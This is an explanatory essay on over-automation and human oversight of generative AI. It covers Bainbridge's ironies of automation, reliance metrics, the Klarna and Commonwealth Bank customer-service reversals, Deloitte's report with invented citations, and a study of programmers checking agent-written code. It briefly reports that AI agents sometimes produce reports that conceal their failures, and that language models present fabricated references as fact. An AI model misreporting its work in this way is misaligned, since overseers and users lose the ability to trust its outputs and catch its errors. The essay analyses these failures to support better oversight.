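# Over-automation and the loss of human control in work with generative AI, and how to keep people's reliance on it healthy

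## What over-automation is, and what people lose when they only supervise

Over-automation means handing so much of a task to a machine that its errors and the loss of human control outweigh the benefit. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in process plants and cockpits, long before chatbots existed. Generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, has brought it into offices, hospitals and schools. These systems now do part of the work of clerks, programmers and doctors, and the people who used to do that work check it instead. This checking is called human oversight, which means that someone monitors an automated system and can stop or overrule it. Oversight is effective only if that person can notice an error and act on it.

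A clerk who answers complaints at an online shop by hand reads each complaint, looks up the order, decides whether to give a refund, writes the reply and sends it. If the shop gives her a drafting tool, she still reads and decides, but an AI system turns her decision into a polite letter, which she corrects before sending. If the shop moves her to approving, the system reads the complaint, looks up the order and shows her a finished reply, refund included, with buttons to accept or reject it. If the shop automates the job fully, the system sends the replies and pays the refunds by itself, while she watches a screen of totals and takes over the conversations the system passes to her.

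The machine writes and the clerk presses a button whether she is drafting or approving. But when she drafts, she knows the case before she sees the text, so she notices a wrong sentence. When she approves, she learns about the case from the text, and can find an error only by going back to the complaint and the order record, which is the work the shop wanted to save. The shop saves little if she checks every time, but her approval catches no errors if she never does.

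### Bainbridge's irony

The classic account of what happens to people in this position is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but can automate only the tasks they can work out how to automate. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, often an arbitrary collection that has been given little thought. She argued that automation makes people worse at the two jobs that usually remain: checking that the automatic system works, and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it doesn't.

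Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator who has to bring a process to a new level makes few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly. A beginner overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades with disuse, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again on the day of the fault. Knowledge of how the process behaves fades as well, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire such knowledge mainly by acting and seeing what happens. Researchers now call this deskilling: the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the practice. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day were living off the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. (Studies of doctors, programmers and students have since begun to test that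 worry for AI.)

The operator also loses a shorter-lived kind of knowledge. People who ran a plant by hand had a mental picture of what it was doing and what it would do next, and they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Someone who takes over in response to an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Because the alarm sounds when something unusual is happening, the operator also needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that moment.

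Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

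Even a fully alert operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because the plant installed the computer to make certain decisions faster than a person can and to take more factors into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it would be good enough to accept or reject them. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She added that the best automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most spending on training, because the job itself no longer provides any.

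Her paper is mainly an argument, and the experiments she cites have mixed results. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had much else to attend to. In another, operators performed worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Bainbridge gives reasons to expect that automating the easy part of a job will make the hard part harder, but she doesn't make a general case against automation.

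The argument also applies to office work, with the important difference that a clerk's time pressure comes from her employer's targets. A reactor's condition keeps changing while its operator thinks, but a complaint about a late parcel can wait until the afternoon. The employer could therefore remove the pressure, and Bainbridge concluded that people solve problems impressively when nobody hurries them.

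Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* that the problem is too little feedback, not too much automation. He said the equipment works properly under normal conditions but doesn't keep the people in charge well enough informed, so they struggle when a situation exceeds what it can handle. He thought better design could fix this without reducing automation. Bainbridge shared much of this view. She warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. But better feedback doesn't give people practice at the work itself. A clerk who can see every step the system took may still not have written a difficult letter for a year.

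### Choosing how much to automate

Engineers have tried to define "more" and "less" automation precisely. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the human does everything without the computer's help, at the second the computer suggests many alternatives, and at the highest the computer is fully autonomous. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which a designer can automate to a different extent. Split into these stages, the clerk's job looks like this.

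| | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Drafting | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk | AI writes, clerk corrects and sends |
| Approving | AI | AI | AI proposes, clerk accepts or rejects | AI |
| Full automation | AI | AI | AI | AI, with the clerk for exceptions |

The table shows a change that the single ladder does not. When the clerk moves from drafting to approving, she keeps a say over the action but loses the two stages that would let her use it well. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed that designers judge such arrangements first by their effects on the person (mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill), and only then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Companies that buy AI systems tend to start instead with what the system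 can do.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named several forms of misjudgement, and the field still uses their terms. Misuse is relying on automation where one should not, and so failing to monitor it or making bad decisions. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

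False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced them to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 replies at the clerk's shop contain a serious error, and that a warning light comes on for all 10 but also for 5% of the sound replies. About 500 of its roughly 510 warnings will be false. A clerk who learns to ignore the light is behaving sensibly, but she will miss the 10 serious errors.

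In Parasuraman and Riley's sense, designers and managers abuse automation when they automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator's role as a by-product of the machine. This comes closest to over-automation as defined above. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the fault behind an operator's mistake may lie with the designer or manager. For example, a clerk misuses the system when she approves a bad refund, but her manager has abused it by giving her 600 refunds to approve in a day.

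### Bias, complacency, awareness and the loop

Several terms describe ways a supervisor can fail, and writers often treat them as the same. One form of automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, the clerk sends a draft reply stating that the customer received the parcel, even though the order record on her screen shows that it came back undelivered. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on what aviation can teach the designers of AI systems, describes a second form among pilots, who failed to act unless the autopilot prompted them.

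Complacency, which comes earlier, means monitoring a system less because it has usually worked. After 300 good drafts, the clerk no longer opens the order record, so she never sees the contradiction. The same article mentions that drivers using adaptive cruise control can become less aware of hazards and slower to respond to them. Putting the order record beside the draft may help a complacent clerk, who has stopped looking it up, but it will do little for a biased one, who had it in view and went with the draft.

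A person needs situation awareness to take over from an automated system. *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, which is perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and projecting what will follow. If the system passes the clerk an angry customer after twenty messages, she may see that he wants a refund without understanding that the system has already promised one. Or she may know about the promise but fail to foresee that he will now dispute the charge with his bank. She can lack situation awareness even if she is attentive, sceptical and skilled.

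The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's role in a process, not how attentive they are. A human in the loop approves each decision, so no reply leaves the shop until the clerk has clicked. A human on the loop watches and steps in when needed, so the replies go out without the clerk's approval, but she can halt them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable, though companies and regulators often treat a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself. A clerk who approves 600 replies a day is in the loop for every one of them, but she may catch fewer errors than a colleague on the loop who picks twenty at random and reads them properly.

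### Measuring whether people rely on AI as far as it deserves

If misuse and disuse are both failures, the aim cannot be simply to increase or reduce trust. Researchers call the aim appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Reliance is what a person does. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it can differ from trust, which is an attitude, as when someone short of time follows a system she distrusts. Asking users how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to learn whether they catch its mistakes.

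Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, offer a way to measure the behaviour. A participant answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. Cases in which both agree from the start reveal nothing about reliance, so the interesting ones are those in which one was right and the other wrong. They yield two rates:

- relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer;
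- relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held on to the first answer.

An ideal user scores 100% on both. A hypothetical participant has 60 such cases. In 40 of them, she was wrong at first and the AI was right, and she switched to its answer in 30, which gives 75%. In the other 20, she was right and the AI was wrong, and she kept her answer in 8, which gives 40%. She usually switched when she should have, but she over-relied on the AI because she also gave up a correct answer in 12 of those 20 cases.

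A plain acceptance rate would hide this. She took the AI's answer in 42 of the 60 cases, or 70%. Another participant could also accept 42 times, by switching in all 40 cases where the AI was right and in only 2 where it was wrong, and he would finish with 58 correct answers against her 38. Had she accepted every AI answer, she would have got 40 right. Her oversight therefore made the joint result slightly worse than no oversight, even though she was right in a third of the disagreements and could have improved it. She lacks calibration, the match between a person's confidence (in the system or in her own check) and how often that system or check is right.

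In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice in only 40.0% of trials when the advice came alone and 37.7% when it came with an explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the experiment gave no evidence that they helped participants tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) likewise say of the wider research that people often cannot distinguish correct from wrong recommendations, and that explanations have rarely brought the benefit designers hoped for. The measures are still unsettled, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of recent studies, found three different views of what reliance is and clear gaps in how researchers measure it.

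### What generative AI changes

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' rates presuppose that somebody knows the right answer, which is a reasonable assumption for whether a scan shows a tumour but much less so for a letter, a report or a computer program. Mitchell and colleagues note that users of generative AI have to evaluate long, open-ended output that often has no single correct version to compare it with. The clerk's draft may grant the right refund, state the wrong deadline and strike a tone that one manager likes and another doesn't, so "accept or reject" poorly describes what she should do with it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) adds personal and moral advice, where there may be no objectively correct answer, and cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. People can still check the factual parts of such output one by one,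 but this takes far longer than comparing two diagnoses.

Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but language models, the text-producing programs behind most of these tools, make errors in the same even prose as their correct answers. They produce hallucinations, which are invented content presented as fact, and Ibrahim and colleagues stress that the wording is as fluent and often as confident as in correct passages. They give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist. A made-up citation looks like a real one, so a hurried reader who checks only its form won't notice the error. According to studies that Mitchell and colleagues review, users take a fluent style, or the mere presence of references, as a sign of accuracy.

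Generative AI also gives people more output to check. Simkute and colleagues describe a shift from producing to evaluating, which they found clearest among programmers, some of whom compared work with a coding assistant to proofreading. In one experiment they review, programmers using the assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. In another, programmers coped with the large number of suggestions by scanning for familiar keywords and structures. Present models write far better code than those early tools, so the productivity result may well not hold today. Scanning is still a concern, because better models make errors rarer, and the human monitors Bainbridge described could not keep watching for rare events.

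AI agents take this further. An agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as files, commands or a browser to carry out several steps towards a goal. These steps may include plans, searches, edits and messages to other programs, and Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate them faster than a person can meaningfully review them. An agent can delete a file or make private data public while the user is still reading about the previous step. The user is also supposed to stop the agent when necessary, even though she wants the work finished.

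In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues conclude that Bainbridge's irony applies to agents, and that supervising them wears down the abilities that supervision needs, though they call the evidence for a lasting decline "emerging". The immediate difficulty of supervising agents is better documented. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save hours and are often right, but they leave developers checking the agent's description of its work rather than the work itself, and agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their failures.

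## Klarna's customer service: automating too far and bringing people back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later, is one of the best-known companies to have handed customer service to generative AI and then publicly regretted how it did so. Its assistant answers customers directly and can manage refunds and returns, so Klarna skipped the drafting and approving stages and fully automated most chats.

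### What Klarna measured and what it estimated

Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant, launched a month earlier, had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. OpenAI, which supplies the underlying technology, published the same figures. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* also reports that customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11, that repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and that satisfaction scores matched those of human agents.

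Klarna measured the number of chats, their length and their ratings, though these are its own figures from a single month. The figure of 700 agents is an estimate, because it depends on how many chats Klarna assumed one agent could handle. Fortune (2024) reported Klarna's forecast that the assistant would improve its results by $40 million.

Klarna's estimate of 700 agents bears little relation to its measurements. If 700 agents shared 2.3 million chats, each would handle almost 3,300 a month. In a working month of 160 hours, that leaves just under 3 minutes per chat, not 11. Either Klarna assumed that agents handle nearly four chats at once, or the 11 minutes included time that customers spent waiting. If they included waiting, much of the fall from 11 minutes to 2 came from eliminating the wait. That benefits customers, but it doesn't show that the assistant solves problems as well as an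 agent does. And if the assistant received mostly easy questions, its chats would have been shorter than average even if agents had answered them.

Klarna acted on these figures. When it released its half-year results in 2024, it said it had cut hundreds of jobs and expected to cut more, according to the Irish Examiner's *Swedish 'buy now pay later' firm Klarna says AI chatbots led to layoffs*.

### The partial reversal

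In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality", as reported in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He wanted customers to know that they could always reach a person, and Klarna was testing a group of employees who would log in remotely, much as Uber drivers do. The pilot had only two agents, according to Mezha.Media's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, a Ukrainian report on the same interview.

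Siemiatkowski hoped that the remote workers would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced human agents Klarna still used, though many headlines presented the pilot as a retreat from AI. Thousands of people had therefore kept answering customers while Klarna was famous for replacing them, and the pilot would change who those people were without taking any chats away from the AI assistant. He clarified his remarks within two weeks, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. In June he told a London audience that the AI agents had helped to reduce costs and that Klarna would also offer human service to VIP customers, as Davis (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service*.

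"Lower quality" is an executive's judgement, not a measurement, and it is hard to reconcile with the satisfaction scores of 2024. Quality may have fallen after the first month, or there may have been a problem from the start that didn't show up in the scores. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to advertise savings to investors and, later, to reassure customers.

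By 2026 the assistant was handling more work than before. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that, in early 2026, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents. This figure is again an estimate, and it measures volume, so it can't be compared with the two-thirds share from 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, Klarna has also resumed recruiting people for more complex cases. So the company now uses AI for routine questions, and people for difficult ones and for customers who ask for a person.

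Klarna's total workforce is a poor measure of how automation affected its customer service. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that the workforce fell from about 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030. But the decline began before the AI assistant existed, and the outsourced agents were not on Klarna's payroll. Financial results are also a poor measure, because they cover the whole business. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue rose by 27% over the year while operating costs outside transactions rose by 16%, and gives "AI-enabled productivity gains" some of the credit. Service for customers with disputed charges could have worsened over the same period.

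### A faster reversal, and a company that kept its staff

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after installing a voice bot to sort incoming calls, but it changed course within weeks. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bot was meant to automate simple requests and free staff for harder ones, but the bank then proposed to dismiss some of the staff it had freed. The bank expected the bot to remove 2,000 calls a week. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that calls rose instead and managers had to roster overtime.

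The Finance Sector Union challenged the job cuts at the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and the bank conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which cites the Australian Financial Review. On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in the Cootamundra Herald. Staff could stay, move to other jobs or leave voluntarily, according to Crozier (2025) in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*.

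The bank admitted only to a staffing error, not that the bot gave bad answers, and calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot. But anyone could count the calls, and a union had an interest in doing so. Klarna's problem was quality, which is harder to see, and fifteen months passed between its announcement and its chief executive expressing regret.

Both companies are in the news because they reversed course, so they can't show how often automation of this kind fails. The best example here of heavy automation that a company has not reversed is Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores. IBTimes UK reported in July 2026 that Ingka's chatbot can handle about 47% of customer enquiries, and that the company retrained many of the employees as interior design advisers instead of eliminating around 8,500 jobs. The design business took in €1.3 billion in 2024. The evidence is thin, though.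 The 47% doesn't show how often the chatbot's answers were right, and the revenue doesn't show how much the retraining contributed. Ingka did keep employees who knew its customers, which would make a mistake easier to undo.

*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey in which only about one AI project in four delivered its promised return. The survey covers more companies than the Klarna case, but it doesn't show that the other projects automated too far, because a project can miss its promised return and still be worth having.

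### When a company has over-automated a class of requests

Whether a company has automated too much depends on which chats it automates, so Klarna could be right to automate two-thirds of them but wrong to automate a different half. It is better to judge each class of similar requests separately. A company has over-automated a class when the saving per contact is smaller than the added chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure. The added chance is the machine's failure rate minus that of the people it replaces. The cost includes repeat contacts, staff time for repairs, compensation and lost customers.

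Suppose a company saves €3.50 on each contact it automates and loses €50 on each failure. When customers ask about payment dates, the assistant fails 5 percentage points more often than a person would. These extra failures cost €2.50 per contact on average, so the company still gains €1. When customers dispute a charge for returned goods, the assistant fails 20 points more often, which costs €10 per contact on average and leaves the company €6.50 worse off. The company breaks even when the assistant's failure rate is 7 percentage points higher than a person's (€3.50 divided by €50).

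If nine contacts in ten concern payment dates, 1,000 contacts give this result:

| | Contacts | Saving | Added failures | Cost of added failures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment dates | 900 | €3,150 | 45 | €2,250 | +€900 |
| Disputed charges | 100 | €350 | 20 | €1,000 | −€650 |
| All contacts | 1,000 | €3,500 | 65 | €3,250 | +€250 |

The company would make €900 instead of €250 if it gave the disputes back to people. A manager who sees only the bottom row could miss this, because that row shows a small profit and an added failure rate of 6.5%, just under break-even.

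Satisfaction scores can hide the same thing. Suppose human agents satisfied 88% of customers with payment questions and 78% of those with disputes, while the assistant satisfies 90% and 60%. If 900 of 1,000 contacts are payment questions and 100 are disputes, both satisfy 870 customers. The company could truthfully announce that its assistant is on par with human agents, even though customers with disputes fare much worse. Whether this happened at Klarna is unknown, but it would explain how the company could report good scores in 2024 and still have regrets in 2025.

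Even a small rise in failures could cancel Klarna's saving from automation. At the first month's rate, the assistant would handle 27.6 million chats a year. IBTimes UK describes the $40 million as an annual gain, which works out to about $1.45 per chat. If that was the saving before any failures, and each failure cost $50, automation would stop saving money at just under 3% added failures. Commonwealth Bank misjudged the saving itself. It had counted on a fall in calls, and without one it had little saving to offset even a low failure rate.

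The rule also explains why a route to a human matters. If a customer with a dispute can reach a competent person at once, a failure might cost €15 instead of €50. The expected cost at 20% added failures then drops to €3 per contact, and automating even the disputes saves money, provided that standby staff cost less than the remaining 50 cents per contact. Those staff also have to be good at disputes, and Bainbridge's worry about lost practice applies to them because the assistant would now handle most disputes.

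In practice the failure rate is the hardest term to measure. Customers who give up don't contact the company again, so a fall in repeat inquiries can mean that more people got an answer or that more people stopped asking. A company can make a fair comparison by sending a random sample of each class to human agents. It also has to decide whose costs to count. If a customer pays an €80 charge she didn't owe, the mistake may cost the company nothing, and a company applying the rule strictly would accept it. The rule also doesn't count lost skill or control.

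### Whether inventors favour replacing people

A company that judges AI mainly by cost will tend to automate too much, because savings are easy to forecast, while the costs of failures come later and often fall on another department's budget. In *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap*, a paper from a conference on technology and work, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) argue that the bias starts earlier, with the inventors. They analysed 24,758 AI patents and found that automation dominates over assistance to people, which they attribute partly to rewards for cutting labour costs in the short term. Siemiatkowski gave a similar explanation for Klarna's lower quality.

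The two studies behind the claim support it only weakly. The 24,758 patents come from *The potential impact of AI innovations on US occupations* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024). The researchers turned US patents from 2015 to 2022 and 17,879 descriptions of job tasks into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then found the most similar patent for each task. They counted the tenth of tasks with the closest matches as affected by AI. Two of them checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed closely on which matches were relevant. But this procedure measures whether a patent and a task concern the same thing, not whether the patent would replace a worker or help one. To study assistance, the researchers ran a separate comparison with newly emerging job titles and concluded that AI would augment some affected occupations, such as neurologists and software engineers, rather than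 replace them.

The claim that patents favour replacement rests on *The Potential Impact of Disruptive AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (Kim, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), which used a smaller set of 3,237 patents. The researchers used how later inventors cited the patents to divide them into "consolidating" ones, which build on existing technology, and "disruptive" ones, which depart from it. A language model then labelled tasks as solo or collaborative, and human annotators checked the labels. Consolidating patents matched solo tasks more often than chance would predict, by 4.8 standard deviations. Disruptive patents also matched solo tasks more often, but by only 1.8 standard deviations, below the 1.96 that a conventional two-sided test requires.

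Even the stronger result concerns solo work, and a tool for solo work need not replace anyone. For example, a program that marks suspicious spots on a scan helps a radiologist who reads scans alone. Constantinides and Quercia concede that the line between assistance and automation is blurry. They give software for planning a patient's therapy as an example of assistance, while Septiandri and colleagues match a patent for such software to an orthodontist's task and count it towards their measure of automation.

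Companies never build some of the systems they patent, and they keep others secret without patenting them. Septiandri and colleagues say that their data do not capture large language models. Kim and colleagues dropped patents from 2020 onwards because these had not had time to collect citations, and they did not test whether anyone lost a job. The patents therefore give a hint about inventors' habits before ChatGPT, but no evidence about the assistants that Klarna and Commonwealth Bank installed.

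Using AI to assist people doesn't always work either. Constantinides and Quercia describe an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which an AI tool was at least as accurate as nearly two-thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses. The radiologists often overruled the tool's confident predictions, and they often followed its uncertain ones even though their own assessments were better.

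## Checking work that looks right: a consultancy report and a coding experiment

The radiologists who gained nothing from an accurate AI tool could at least read each scan themselves. Someone who receives a finished report or computer program often has little else to judge it by, and it may contain a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references that Deloitte's reviewers and a government official had both missed. An experiment with programmers later recorded where such checks fail.

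### Deloitte's invented references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system it uses to automate penalties for people on income support. With the department's consent, Deloitte used a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. Shortly before delivery, the team also used AI tools for two editing jobs, according to a Deloitte letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The team gave the tools its source list and draft citations and asked for complete citations in a standard style. It also asked them to shorten its summary of a court case.

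Deloitte had trained everyone on the team to compare AI output with the sources, and staff reviewed the output before using it. According to the letter, this review corrected some errors and missed others. Three days before delivery, an official at the client listed 12 faults in the draft's footnotes, in an email released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official had evidently tried the links, but the invented books and articles had none, so this check could not expose them.

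Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. According to Cyber Daily, he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues. He could notice an unfamiliar title because he knew the field, while the official could judge the citation only by its form.

The Australian Financial Review put the findings to the department on 22 August 2025. Lisa Burton Crawford, a legal scholar, had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. The report cited one of them in six footnotes, each time with a different page range. Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation attributed to a Federal Court judge. Deloitte had misspelled the judge's name and cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that contain neither those paragraphs nor the quotation.

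Deloitte first reacted with another quick check that missed the problem. On the afternoon of the first enquiry, it planned to tell the newspaper that "the content of each article referenced is accurate" and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. Later, officials at the department knew that the report contained false references and went through its 141 footnotes one by one to find them. They noted that some works did not exist and that they couldn't find others, but they also missed errors. Five footnotes cite an ombudsman's report with the wrong number (3 instead of 2), and the officials marked three of these citations as wrong and two as accurate.

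Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September. Its covering letter, in a second set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists corrected citations, a revised summary of the court case and edits for clarity. Deloitte also added a note on the AI tool it had used to analyse code. Tadros and Karp (2025) reported in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte had deleted more than a dozen non-existent references and footnotes. The public notice for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025) mentions only "a small number of corrections".

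Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Those may well be sound, since false footnotes don't make a recommendation wrong. But Deloitte proposed replacing the invented book with the same real book chapter in all six footnotes that had cited it. This suggests that the claims were never based on the pages cited for them, which left readers with no source to check them against.

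The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11. Deloitte said it had told the department what caused the errors, but the department disputed this, saying Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause. According to the Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, finance officials later told senators that Deloitte had refunded the money, which was less than a quarter of the contract's value. Deloitte (2025) apologised in writing on 14 October. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that in December the Finance Department was reviewing whether to keep Deloitte on its list of approved suppliers. By then the firm had faced a similar controversy over AI errors in a report for a Canadian provincial government.

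If Deloitte's account of the editing job is right, its staff could have found many of the inventions by comparing the works cited in the output with the source list they had given the tool. That list was complete, so any work not on it had to be an addition. The comparison would have taken an hour or two and required no knowledge of welfare law. The team's training covered a general duty to review AI output against its sources, but a reviewer can't work out from a general duty which comparison would expose the likely error.

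### Where the programmers' checks failed

Deloitte did not say how many errors its reviewers caught, so the case can't show how well such reviews work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the code themselves, so they could count the ones people missed. They gave 36 people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python six small tasks each, and an AI agent wrote the code. Participants could read and edit it, run it with their own examples, and ask the agent questions. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers told them beforehand that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

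In each of two rounds, each participant received one correct program, one with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and one with a visible failure that the checks caught and a comment pointed to. The researchers varied the order between participants. They lost the result of one silent-defect task. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the remaining 71 (39%).

The researchers worked out from recordings and logs how far each participant had got:

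| Stage reached | Tasks | Share of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 37% |

Participants fixed two further defects without going through all these stages, which makes 28.

Lack of effort explains little of this, because participants did no more than the required checks in only six tasks. The largest drop was the 25 tasks in which participants checked something, but nothing relevant. In 23 tasks they made only generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Once they had tested something relevant, only about one task in seven or eight dropped out at each later stage.

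A program that works out how much each member of an organisation owes shows why a generic check fails. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it too. With invented amounts, three tests give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Defective total |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of €80 | €80 | €80 |
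| Approved charge of €80, cancelled charge of €20 | €80 | €80 |
| Approved charge of €80, refund of €80 | €0 | €80 |

The first test is generic. The second checks a real requirement, but the program handles cancellations correctly, so this test cannot reveal the problem with refunds. Only the third exposes the defect, and tests without a refund would all pass, however many the tester ran. The tester also has to know that the answer should be zero, because €80 looks like an ordinary bill. In five of the 71 tasks, participants produced evidence like this that revealed a defect but did not see what it meant.

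Some participants asked the agent to write the tests. This can work, but an agent that has confused refunds with cancellations may write a test that expects €80. The test then passes even though the program is wrong, because the agent made the same mistake in both. One participant did better by noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said the program should treat them alike. The participant tried that case, and the program failed.

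The billing defect was the easiest to find, and participants fixed it in 9 of 12 tasks. The hardest was in a program meant to merge overlapping classes held in the same room. It also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from nine to ten and the next from ten to eleven, and only 1 of 12 participants fixed it. The 39% is an average over the six defects the researchers chose, and a different six could have produced a quite different figure.

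### Confidence, skill and the effect of a visible failure

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their program met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Participants then saw their results, but their confidence hardly fell in the second round. Average confidence was 4.08 even on the class-merging program, where 11 of 12 participants missed the defect. A manager will therefore learn very little about whether work is correct by asking people how sure they are.

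Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who found one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the task where they found the defect. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although some of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

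They also typed for a smaller share of that time. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have been reading or thinking during the pauses. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successful checks from failed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. An employer who measures oversight by counting clicks or messages could therefore reward the wrong people.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the trend was statistically significant. People who had delegated a lot of work to AI agents were no better at finding the agents' mistakes than people who had delegated little. These results fit Bainbridge's argument that supervisors need the skills of the job they supervise,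 and they cast doubt on the idea that practice in using AI is enough to make someone a good checker.

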